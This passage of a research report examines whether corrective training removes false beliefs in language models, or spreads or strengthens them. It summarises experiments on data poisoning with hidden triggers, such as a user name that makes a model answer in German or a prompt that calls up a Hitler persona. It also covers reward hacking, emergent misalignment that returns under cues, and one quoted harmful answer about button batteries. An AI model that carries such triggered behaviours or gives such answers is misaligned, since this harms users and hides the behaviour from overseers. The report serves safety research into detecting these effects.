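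The damage probably spread because the models represent these subjects in overlapping ways. In an early layer of the original Mistral model, the representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other areas, while that of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. The damage followed the same pattern. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares just two areas, but it fits the idea that changing shared weights affects whatever else depends on them.

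This is spillover, not the return of a false belief. Suppressing refusals in one area made them less common in others too, whereas a rebound would have made them more common there. The experiment also didn't involve a false claim that the models could have stopped stating but still relied on. In the cake model, the equivalent would be a correction that stopped it from saying "450 °F" for cakes but also made it avoid that temperature for pizza, where it may be right. That side effect would be harmful, but it wouldn't strengthen the false belief about cakes.

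## Can adding correct examples strengthen an unwanted behaviour elsewhere?

Adding good examples to a model's training data usually weakens the effect of the bad ones. But if the bad examples share a feature that the good ones lack, the model can learn from the contrast when to behave badly. In experiments from November 2026, this contrast made several unwanted behaviours much more common when the feature was present, while they stayed rare without it.

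Suppose that all the false recipes in the cake model's training data begin with the name of the same website. Those recipes fit two patterns: 450 °F could go with cake recipes in general or only with that website. Once correct recipes from other websites are added, only the second pattern fits the data. The model may then give most users the right temperature but use 450 °F more consistently when a prompt mentions the website. This differs from displacement, in which probability moves between answers to the same prompt, because the false answer becomes tied to particular prompts.

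### German answers from lists of numbers

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, first produced this effect with training data that showed no sign of the unwanted behaviour. They used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another copy of the same model. To make the "poisoned" examples, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so none contained a German word. To make the "clean" examples, they had the same model continue similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

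The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ten everyday questions, such as how they were and whether they could tell a short story. Copies trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael. Copies trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time, but never anyone else. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific idea that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

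Training on the larger dataset also took about 21 times as many steps, so the extra training might have caused the change. To check, the researchers trained models on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and these models never answered in German. Models trained on 100,000 poisoned lists answered in German at most 4.0% of the time, and about as often for unfamiliar names as for Michael.

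Replacing some of the poisoned data with clean data also increased the effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German replies to Michael rose from 0% when all the lists were poisoned to 58.7% when 30% were, then fell back to 0% when none were. A second set of runs peaked at 46.0%, with 35% of the lists poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

When the researchers removed all names from the training data, German replies disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, since replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German replies to 0%. The model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behaviour, even with 100,000 clean ones.

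The effect was even stronger in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, where the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. But with 50,000 or more poisoned lists, this model learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data. Clean data was necessary only when the number of poisoned lists was intermediate.

### Bird names, reward hacking and images of digits

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments that did not depend on subliminal learning.

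| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour | Trigger present, poisoned data only | Trigger present, clean data added | Trigger absent, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | Gives harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
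| Digit images | Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one no longer in use, such as "Arctic Yager", from a book published in 1838. James and Alice received names from the same book that are still in use. The researchers then asked about other subjects, including energy, disease and military technology. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B usually answered Michael as if it were the 19th century.

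Longer training is an unlikely explanation here too. With training sets of 5,000 examples each, this happened in 39 to 61% of answers to Michael when 2 to 15% of the examples were poisoned, but in at most 4.9% when all of them were. These rates are probably too high, though, because the AI model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted, all from Gemma, and found a coherent 19th-century character in only 55.5%. Even if the true rate for Qwen was about half the reported 71.9%, it would still be far above 8.1%.

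One version of the bird experiment tested something close to a correction by giving James and Alice the modern names of the *same* birds whose outdated names had gone to Michael. These clean examples directly contradicted the poisoned ones, providing the clearest contrast, and they strengthened the effect more than other current names from the book did. In training sets with 4% poisoned examples, the rate for Michael was 60.1% instead of 39.8% in Qwen, and 74.3% instead of 32.0% in Gemma.

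Reward hacking means satisfying a task's scoring rule while defeating the task's purpose. In one training example, the task was to define "genetic algorithm", and a greater proportion of technical keywords would earn a higher score, so the answer was little more than a list of keywords. The researchers paired such examples with a prompt in which they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. This is a form of inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave out the request afterwards, hoping that the model will then behave that way only when asked. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, under a prompt with a simple instruction to be a helpful assistant.

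The researchers trained each model on 970 examples and tested it on unrelated questions. Under the grading prompt, models trained on 194 reward-hacking examples and 776 clean ones gave more than twice as many misaligned answers as models trained only on reward-hacking examples. Testing only the second group would have shown little sign of danger. One misaligned answer told a worried relative that button batteries were safe for a child to swallow. The original model's rate under the same prompt was 4.3%. The reported rates are slightly inflated because the researchers tested each model at the stage of training that produced the most misaligned answers.

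The image experiment comes closest to a correction that works where a developer checks but does harm elsewhere. A small network learned from pictures of handwritten digits. The poisoned pictures showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white square in one corner, all wrongly labelled as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network mistook 83.5% of pictures of 0 to 4 for a 7 even when they had no square.

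Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the square removed that error. But the network then mistook 60.5% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the square for 7s, up from 9.8%, although it had never been trained to do so. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. All the networks were trained for the same number of steps, so the extra pictures of 0 to 4 caused the increase.

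### How contrast strengthens the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Suppose that a poisoned example has two features: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. The name is a small part of the prompt, so let the task have size 1 and the trigger size 0.3. The model predicts how strongly the trait appears by giving each feature a weight:

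predicted trait = 1 × task weight + 0.3 × trigger weight

The prediction should equal 1 for a poisoned example. A task weight of 1 and a trigger weight of 0 would fit, but so would a task weight of 0 and a trigger weight of 3.33. The researchers use ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty represents fine-tuning's tendency to keep a model close to its starting point. The first solution has a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 11.1, so ridge regression puts most of the weight on the task.

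If the penalty is only just large enough to decide between exact solutions, the best weights are:

- task weight = 1 ÷ (1² + 0.3²) = 0.917
- trigger weight = 0.3 ÷ (1² + 0.3²) = 0.275

The task therefore contributes 0.917 to the prediction, and the trigger contributes 0.3 × 0.275, or about 0.083. When Michael asks an everyday question, the prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted trait is only about 8% of its full strength, probably too weak to notice.

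Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so the prediction for them should be 0, which requires a task weight of 0. The trigger weight then has to rise to 3.33 to keep fitting the poisoned examples, and the trigger now accounts for the whole prediction.

With such a tiny penalty, a single clean example would be enough, which is unrealistic. The researchers' full formula gives the penalty some force, so the number of examples matters:

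L = 1 ÷ [1 + c ÷ P + c ÷ (a + q × C)]

L is the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger without the task. P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the two kinds of example, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty limits the task and trigger weights, respectively. For features of size 1 and 0.3, c is 11.1 times a. With no clean examples and almost no penalty, L is 1 ÷ (1 + 11.1), or about 8%, the same as in the simplified calculation.

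For their own illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500, which makes the trigger weaker than in the example above. With 5,000 poisoned examples and closely matching clean ones (q = 1), the formula gives these results:

| Clean examples | Share of the trait shown with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 36.6% |
| 5,000 | 62.6% |
| 100,000 | 76.0% |

The last figure is close to the observed 72.0%, but the match isn't evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and the formula doesn't directly predict how often a model will answer in German. The better evidence is that the formula reproduces the pattern of the results. It predicts that unrelated clean data won't help, that the effect will peak at an intermediate share of poisoned data, and that too few poisoned examples will have little effect however many clean ones there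 are.

Measurements inside two of the models also fit the explanation. The researchers identified the change in internal activity that occurs when someone tells Qwen3-8B to answer in German. Training on poisoned lists alone moved the model's activity a little in this direction, scoring 100 for Michael and 51 for other names. With clean lists added, the score for Michael was 600, while the change for other names was almost unrelated to German.

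The theory predicts that poisoned examples alone should have almost no effect, no matter how many there are, but Gemma learned from 50,000 of them. The formula also leaves out some effects of the training method. The German replies appeared with an adaptive optimiser, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with a simpler one. Apart from the digit network, the experiments used only two small language models.

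The same reasoning suggests that clean examples *with* the trigger should weaken the behaviour, because they show that the behaviour doesn't always follow the trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which reports six experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights and unwanted behaviours ranging from writing in capital letters to giving dangerous medical advice. When they replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion.

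They also paired a small set of clean examples with many different prompts that didn't ask for the bad behaviour. Compared with ordinary inoculation prompting, this made the behaviour less likely to appear under other prompts that didn't ask for it. These results are consistent with those of Clarke and colleagues, since contrasting examples can weaken a behaviour when the trigger is absent while strengthening it when the trigger is present.

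### Misconduct that remains under cues

Good data can also leave some of a behaviour in place without strengthening it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of misconduct makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The three methods were mixing in good data, training on good data later, and adding prompts during training that make the misconduct seem acceptable. All three often made models appear safe on standard questions, but harmful answers returned when prompts resembled the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

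In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish or seafood dishes made with a dangerous ingredient or step, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish or seafood. The model gave no harmful answers when the user was simply bored, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. When 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to at most 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. With 20% insecure code, the rate under this prompt was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates under this prompt were 43.3% with 90% insecure code and 31.2% with 20%. More good data therefore reduced harmful answers under this prompt, though by much less than developers might hope.

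When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, its harmful answers under the coding prompt were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code. They trained extra models to check, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. This resembles homeopathic learning, but the wish was one of eight questions, and the overall rate of harmful answers moved the other way.

Later training most closely resembles correcting an existing belief, because the model sees the good examples after it has learned the bad behaviour. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, harmful answers nearly disappeared from the standard tests. Under the coding prompt, they fell to 0.41%, slightly above the original model's 0%. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which safety training eliminated misconduct in chat-like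 tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests of models acting as agents.

The table below compares models trained with and without permissive prompts when given the same cue. In the first four rows, the permissive prompt said that the bad code or advice was for teaching, and the cue was a similar classroom request. In the last two, the cue was the exact permissive prompt.

| Model and training data | Behaviour under the cue | Trained without permissive prompt | Trained with permissive prompt |
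|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code by Claude | Harmful answers | 64.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, its own insecure code | Harmful answers | 44.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice by Qwen | Harmful answers | 67.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own bad security advice | Harmful answers | 65.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers (five datasets) | Harmful answers | 17.9–24.9% | 0.2–8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, answers that fit Hitler's biography | Says its name is Hitler | 0% | nearly 100% |

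In the first five rows, the permissive prompts greatly reduced the misconduct, even under cues that brought some of it back. The researchers say all three measures often had this effect. The remaining misconduct mostly reflected residual influence rather than a rebound.

The last row shows a real increase. The training data contained 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Models trained without a permissive prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. The researchers also trained ten models with the permissive prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, training with the prompt largely or completely prevented the behaviour when the prompt was absent. But when the researchers restored the prompt, those nine almost always claimed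 to be Hitler, while models that had never been trained with it did not.

The permissive prompt had become a trigger for the Hitler persona. This is less surprising than the increase in German replies, because the training data paired the prompt with Hitler's answers. Some of the other prompts that brought out the persona were much harder to predict. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at a substantial rate.

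### What about false beliefs?

Most of these experiments measured a model's language, character or willingness to give harmful advice, not whether it relied on a particular false claim. Researchers used the wrong trivia answers, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun, to test whether models would give harmful answers to other questions. They did not test whether the models would use the false position of Mars in other tasks, such as writing an astronomy program.

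The bird experiment included one question with a factual answer, about the number of US states, but the published rates combine it with nine broader questions. The digit network learned something like a false fact, that certain pictures show a 7, but a small image classifier may be a poor guide to how a language model handles facts.

Timing also limits the comparison, because the models in the study of homeopathic learning saw good and bad examples together, whereas a correction comes after the false belief. In the experiment with insecure code, where good training came later, harmful answers became much rarer even under the cue. Contrast might still have some effect in later training, since the model starts with what it learned from the false examples, but nothing in that experiment suggests that this effect outweighs the benefit of the good training.

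Homeopathic learning also occurred mainly where the bad examples had taught the model little on their own. When Clarke and colleagues used risky financial advice, 200 or more examples paired with a malicious prompt were enough to produce harmful answers at least 44.0% of the time under that prompt. Adding clean data mostly stopped such answers under other prompts and left the rate under the malicious one about the same or slightly higher. A false belief obvious enough to need correcting may likewise become confined to certain prompts without growing much stronger there.

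The digit experiment shows that this isn't guaranteed. The network already made the error often on ordinary pictures of 0 to 4, and the clean data removed it there but spread it to pictures of other digits with the white square. For a language model, the risk should be greatest when the false documents share a feature that the corrections lack, such as the marker on Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents. If a researcher corrected the cake temperature using only documents without the marker, the model might learn to use 350 °F in general and 450 °F after the marker. Including the marker in some of the corrections should weaken that association, as in the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues. If the falsehood came from the web, a developer may not know which feature to include.

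## Which comparison groups would reveal a rebound?

To detect a rebound, researchers need to know how much influence a falsehood would have had without the correction, and what the same correction does to a model that never held the false belief. Tian and Rizoiu made both comparisons in their study of capital cities, and other experiments on models and people suggest further controls. The design proposed below combines these comparisons and controls, but none of these researchers ran it in full.

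### Two histories and two continuations

The researchers would start with identical copies of one model. They would train some copies on documents containing the falsehood (F), such as recipes that bake cakes at 450 °F, and the others on matching documents containing the truth (T), with 350 °F in the same places. Each copy would then get the same amount of further training, either correction (C), which teaches the true figure, or replay (R), which never mentions baking temperatures.

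The truthfully trained copies are a better comparison than the original model because training can damage a model even when it teaches true facts. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals. On a broad knowledge test, it then scored 4.4 percentage points lower than the original model but only 0.3 points lower than a copy trained on the true capitals, so the falsehood explained little of the loss.

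Let B be the false-belief score, the percentage of answers on a given test that fit the falsehood. B(F,C) is the score of models that learned the falsehood and then received the correction, and the other three groups follow the same pattern. Then:

residual influence = B(F,C) − B(T,C)

rebound = [B(F,C) − B(F,R)] − [B(T,C) − B(T,R)], if this is positive

The first bracket is the effect of the correction on models that learned the falsehood, and the second is its effect on models that learned the truth. Rearranging the terms gives the same quantity in another form, as the falsehood's influence after correction minus its influence after replay:

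rebound = [B(F,C) − B(T,C)] − [B(F,R) − B(T,R)]

Tian and Rizoiu applied the same formula to accuracy in their guessing game, so the sign is reversed, and a negative result means the correction did more harm to the falsely trained models. Accuracy can fall without any increase in false belief, as it did in their study.

### A worked example

Suppose that the four groups of cake models get these invented scores. The downstream test asks for oven programs without naming a temperature.

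| History and continuation | Direct question | Downstream test |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood, then replay (F,R) | 90% | 30% |
| Falsehood, then correction (F,C) | 5% | 42% |
| Truth, then replay (T,R) | 4% | 10% |
| Truth, then correction (T,C) | 2% | 12% |

The correction seems to have worked almost perfectly on the direct question. Residual influence is 5 − 2 = 3 points, and the rebound formula gives (5 − 90) − (2 − 4) = −83, so there is no rebound. On the downstream test, residual influence is 42 − 12 = 30 points and the rebound is (42 − 30) − (12 − 10) = 10 points, because the correction raised the falsehood's influence from 20 points to 30.

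Without the F,R group, the researchers would have to compare 42% with the score before the correction. If that earlier score was 50%, they would conclude that the correction had helped, although replay alone would have lowered the score to 30%. A false belief can weaken during training that doesn't address it. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model on programming tasks that avoided its false belief about how Python rounds numbers. The share of answers that followed the belief still fell from 61% to 37% in one run, and from 62% to 56% in another.

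Without the T,C group, the whole 12-point rise from 30% to 42% would look like a rebound. But if the T,C score had been 25%, the correction would have raised the score by 15 points in models that had never learned the falsehood, compared with 12 points in models that had. Leaving out the T,R group causes a similar problem. If its score had been 1% instead of 10%, the correction would have added 11 points in the truthfully trained models, and only 1 point of the 12-point rise would be a rebound.

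Without the F,C group, the researchers might predict a score of 32% by adding the 2-point effect in truthfully trained models to the 30% score after replay. The rebound is the 10-point gap between that prediction and the actual 42%.

### Why the formula needs a second condition

The formula can give a positive result even when the correction has slightly reduced the false belief. Suppose the scores were 30% for F,R, 29% for F,C, 15% for T,R and 4% for T,C. The formula gives (29 − 30) − (4 − 15) = 10 points, the same as before, but only because the truthfully trained models improved by 11 points while the falsely trained models improved by 1. The false belief resisted correction but did not grow stronger, so researchers should report a rebound only if B(F,C) is also higher than B(F,R).

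This condition also protects against a problem with scales. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from lung cancer. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times for people with both. If the extra risks simply added up, the combined figure would be 30.9, and if the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The combined risk is therefore higher than expected on the additive scale but much lower than expected on the multiplicative scale.

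Whether a false-belief score shows a rebound can also depend on the scale. Suppose a correction raises the score from 50% to 60% in falsely trained models and from 2% to 6% in truthfully trained ones. The rebound is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. But if we compare odds (the probability of the false answer divided by the probability of any other), the rebound disappears, because the odds rise by half in the first group and roughly triple in the second. The increase within the falsely trained group remains an increase on any scale that keeps the scores in order.

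In the cake example, the rebound also appears on the log-odds scale, where the rise is 0.52 for the falsely trained models and 0.20 for the others. Percentage points should probably remain the main measure, because they show how many extra oven programs would be wrong. Berrington de González and Cox likewise warn against choosing a scale that simplifies the statistics but is hard to interpret. Researchers could choose the main scale before they see the results and report the other as a check.

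### Three more groups

The four groups can't explain why a correction caused a rebound, or whether it would harm a model that had never met the claim. Three additions would help:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the correction itself teach the falsehood? | Models with no training on the claim, after correction and after replay |
| Does any correction have this effect? | Falsely trained models corrected on this claim and on an unrelated one |
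| Does the correction need to supply the truth? | A bare denial and a correction with a replacement |

Models in the first comparison would train on ordinary text during the history stage. The truthfully trained models are a poor substitute, because thousands of documents giving 350 °F may keep them from picking up 450 °F from a denial. Ecker and colleagues used a similar design with people in their 2020 study of unfamiliar claims. They grouped 371 participants by whether each person saw the claims and whether each saw fact-checks. A week later, they measured how closely participants' reasoning matched the false claims, on a scale from 0 to 10.

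| | No fact-check | Fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the claim | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Had seen the claim | 5.31 | 5.04 |

The rebound formula gives a seemingly reassuring score of (5.04 − 5.31) − (5.40 − 5.06) = −0.61. The score is this low partly because the fact-checks increased false reasoning among people who had not seen the claims, from 5.06 to 5.40, though follow-up experiments did not find this increase again. Researchers should still report the effect on this group separately, because a correction that teaches the falsehood to everyone would lower the rebound score.

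The wording of a denial may affect whether a rebound occurs. Prike and colleagues suspected that odd denials explained an earlier backfire result, but they didn't vary how odd the denials were. Researchers could test this by training some models on documents that explain where the 450 °F figure came from and others on documents that deny it without explanation.

The second comparison tests whether the style or format of the correction documents affects scores. It would use documents of the same type and length about an unrelated claim, such as the opening date of a bridge. If falsely trained models scored 41% on the oven test after this training, most of the rise from 30% to 42% would not be due to correcting the cake temperature.

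Such broad effects are plausible. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about AI models with particular hidden behaviours. This training also made the model more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The average probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%, and the figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. A correction made of synthetic documents could have a similar effect, and the model might then accept false claims more readily in general.

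In the third comparison, some models would learn only that cakes do not bake at 450 °F, while others would learn only that they bake at 350 °F. The denial doesn't supply a true answer, so probability may shift to "232 °C", which is the same temperature, or to another wrong one. The denial also repeats the false figure, while the replacement doesn't mention it. Teaching a third group both statements would separate the effect of repeating the false figure from the effect of leaving out the true one.

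Studies of people have used similar comparison groups. Johnson and Seifert compared denials with and without evidence of arson, and the vaccine study by Ecker and colleagues included a group that saw only the myths. Researchers should also test every form of correction on truthfully trained models, since a document that repeats "450 °F" may affect them too.

### Scoring true, false and other answers

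A single false-belief score can be misleading because it also depends on how often the model makes unrelated mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues avoided this by counting true, false and other answers separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to misread "at most" as "less than", so it left out prices of exactly $9 when counting prices of at most $9. The model then wrote its own practice tasks and trained on the solutions it produced that matched an answer key. The table shows the results after three rounds of practice, with two runs for each type of practice.

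| Further training | True answers | False answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Unrelated tasks | 4%, 4% | 61%, 71% | 34%, 26% |
| Tasks with mostly correct answer keys | 23%, 29% | 61%, 55% | 16%, 16% |
| Tasks whose answer keys followed the misreading | 2%, 3% | 83%, 88% | 14%, 9% |

In the first run, false answers fell to 61% both with unrelated tasks and with mostly correct keys, so that score alone doesn't show that the correction had any effect of its own. The correction also raised true answers to 23%, while the unrelated tasks only replaced some false answers with other mistakes.

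The last row shows how a false-belief score can rise without much change in belief. Practice with the wrong answer keys increased false answers by 8 and 13 points, mainly because the model made fewer other mistakes. Among answers that were correct under either reading, 94% already followed the misreading before this practice, and that share rose only to 98% and 97%. Chauhan and colleagues concluded that the model had become better at counting under the same misreading. A correction could also raise the score this way, for example by making a model better at writing working oven programs, including those set to 450 °F.

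The score can also rise because a model has become less competent. In the capitals game, a model that guesses at random picks the false capital one time in eight, so a competent model that started guessing would choose it more often without believing it. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often a model picks the false answer with how often it picks other wrong answers that nobody taught. Among the wrong answers of truthfully trained models, 14 to 19% were the false capital, close to the one in seven expected by chance. The share was 33 to 37% for models that had learned the false capitals, and about 3% after the correction that ruined their performance in the game.

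In the oven test, the researchers could count programs set to 450 °F, 350 °F and a wrong temperature that the documents never mentioned, such as 425 °F. If 450 °F and 425 °F both became more common after the correction and 350 °F became less common, the model probably got worse at choosing temperatures. An increase in 450 °F alone would be better evidence of a rebound.

### Varying the amount of correction

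Testing only one amount of correction might miss a rebound that occurs at another. A small amount might change only the wording of direct answers, while a large amount might also change the programs. The effect could also peak at an intermediate amount, as the German answers did when Clarke and colleagues varied the share of clean data.

The researchers could give different groups 0, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 correction documents and add replay text to bring each group's total to 4,000 documents, so that all groups train for the same length of time. The group with no correction documents is the replay group. Truthfully trained models should receive the same amounts to let the researchers calculate the rebound at each level of correction.

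Testing the models several times during training takes less compute, and Tian and Rizoiu tested theirs after 512 and 2,048 updates. But a model tested early has had less correction and less training, so researchers need to compare its score with that of a replay model at the same stage.

The study of "at most" shows that the effect doesn't depend only on the number of correct examples. One run used 123 tasks with almost entirely correct keys over three rounds and reached 58% true answers. Another run, which started from a more weakly implanted misreading, used about 195 such tasks but reached only 29%. The researchers could not fully explain when the improvement came, partly because the total amount of practice shrank as the number of corrective tasks grew. Keeping total practice constant would avoid that problem.

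The first run also shows why researchers should include questions for which the old belief gives the correct answer. If no price in the list is exactly $9, "at most $9" and "less than $9" give the same count. On such lists, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% before the practice to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six, because the model more often counted the next price above the limit. But on lists that did contain the limit, the share of correct answers rose to 88%. For the cake model, an equivalent question would be about a dish that does need 450 °F, such as some pizzas.

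### Testing many claims in one model

Training a separate model for every group and every claim would be expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run, including one that taught a model about invented people and places. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training text, and the results of five earlier studies still held.

The same approach could put all four groups in one model. The researchers would take perhaps 80 claims, teach a random 40 as falsehoods and the true versions of the rest, then correct a random half of each set. Other models would get the same claims in different groups, so that differences between claims would not distort the comparison. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* made a similar comparison in people. Each participant rated three false claims that they had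 seen fact-checked before the Olympics and three new ones.

The weakness is that correcting one claim may affect another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by briefly training a model on the material for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no sign of interference. But when they applied the test to standard benchmarks, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points.

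Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments are more likely to interfere with each other when they target similar behaviour, as 40 corrections written in the same style would. An uncorrected claim in such a model is also closer to the group corrected on an unrelated claim than to a true replay group, because the model has been trained on corrections of other claims. Researchers should therefore also train some models on a single claim and check that the results agree.

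### Models whose history nobody can rerun

Developers can measure part of a rebound in a deployed model without retraining it from scratch. They make two copies of the model, correct one and give the other replay. Comparing B(F,C) with B(F,R) then shows whether correcting a falsehood the model learned naturally made its oven programs worse. Without the truthfully trained groups, developers can't calculate residual influence or tell whether the correction would have had the same effect on a model without the false belief.

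If the correction has already happened, saved versions of the model from before and after it may help. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated how much training on particular texts helped a model to predict them, without training a second model. They used a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in score for trained texts) − (change in score for untrained texts)

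A developer could compare corrected claims with similar false claims left uncorrected. If use of the false figures rose from 30% to 42% for the corrected claims and from 30% to 38% for the uncorrected ones, the estimated effect of the correction would be an increase of 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points.

This method assumes that both sets of claims would have changed by the same amount without the correction. That is doubtful if the developer corrected the claims with the highest scores, because regression to the mean would lower those scores anyway and might hide a rebound. It would be better to list 200 known falsehoods, correct a random 100 and leave the rest for later. Because the assignment is random, the developer could compare the two sets using only scores from after the correction, though Lesci and colleagues note that comparing the changes in scores usually gives a more precise estimate.

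The choice of scale also matters. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment (2019)* points out that two groups can follow parallel trends on one scale but not on its logarithm. If one set of claims goes from 10% to 15% and another from 30% to 45%, both have risen by half, but the first has gained 5 percentage points and the second 15.

Developers can also approximate the missing histories if they still have the model from the end of pretraining. Nutter and colleagues trained that earlier version on synthetic documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the finished model:

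new model = finished model + (pretrained model after the documents − pretrained model)

This method, called grafting, implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B slightly less strongly than training the finished model directly (82 against 93 on a scale of 100), but avoided 73% of the increase in belief in unrelated made-up things. A developer could graft the falsehood onto one copy and the truth onto another, then give each correction and replay. The results would show how this model responds to an implanted belief, which may differ from how it responds to one it learned from the web.

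Someone who can only send prompts to the corrected model can learn much less. If the model answers "350 °F" when asked, but its programs set ovens to 450 °F far more often than to other wrong temperatures, the falsehood may still be affecting those programs. But if 42% of its programs use 450 °F, prompting can't show whether the figure would have been 30% or 60% without the correction.

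## What should be measured, and how many trained models are needed?

A study of rebound needs tests that range from direct questions about the claim to tasks that merely depend on it. It also needs enough separately trained models to tell a rebound from ordinary differences between training runs. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 10-point rebound takes about 46 models in each of the four groups, or about 8 in each if the researchers can match the groups closely.

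### Tests from near to far

Slocum and colleagues designed their tests to measure "belief depth", meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way. Belief depth has three parts. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that don't mention it. The second, robustness, is whether the model keeps to the claim when someone tells it to think again or argues against it. The third is whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for other things it has learned. The same tests can measure what is left of a false belief after a correction.

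| Test | Example for the cake claim |
|---|---|
| Direct question | How hot should the oven be for a sponge cake? |
| Paraphrase or translation | The same question in other words, or in Korean |
| Consequence | What safety rules does a commercial bakery need for its ovens? |
| Estimate | How much does a bakery spend each year on oven maintenance? |
| Decision | Write a cake program for a smart oven |
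| Challenge | Are you sure? Other sources disagree |
| Internal signal | Does the model's activity mark "cakes bake at 450 °F" as true? |

The same model can be given all the tests in any order, because answering questions doesn't change its weights and each test can start in a new conversation. With people, a question can remind them of a claim and so affect their later answers.

A test is useful only if the falsehood affected performance on it. Researchers should run the battery before the correction and keep the tasks on which falsely and truthfully trained models clearly differ. Khan and colleagues recommend a similar check before unlearning, and one benchmark failed it because the models had barely learned the material they were supposed to forget. Another benchmark had 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so after a random split, about half of the questions to be forgotten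 also appeared in the set to be kept. Khan and colleagues also planted two realistic coding errors, and each time the training finished normally but didn't teach the material properly.

### How implanted beliefs performed

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, prompts and synthetic documents made models use implanted claims in related tasks, but direct editing often implanted one detail of a claim without the rest. Models trained on English documents gave the false answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

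When the researchers made the training documents more varied but kept their number at 40,000, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the claim had much more effect on reasoning and tasks. A developer who used only direct questions would have rated a shallow belief and a deep one about the same.

To test robustness, the researchers told models that their recent training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models often abandoned prompted beliefs but kept most beliefs from documents. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference, and models changed sides partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time.

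Some models passed one test and failed another. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A corrected model might likewise reject 450 °F when questioned but still write it into an oven program.

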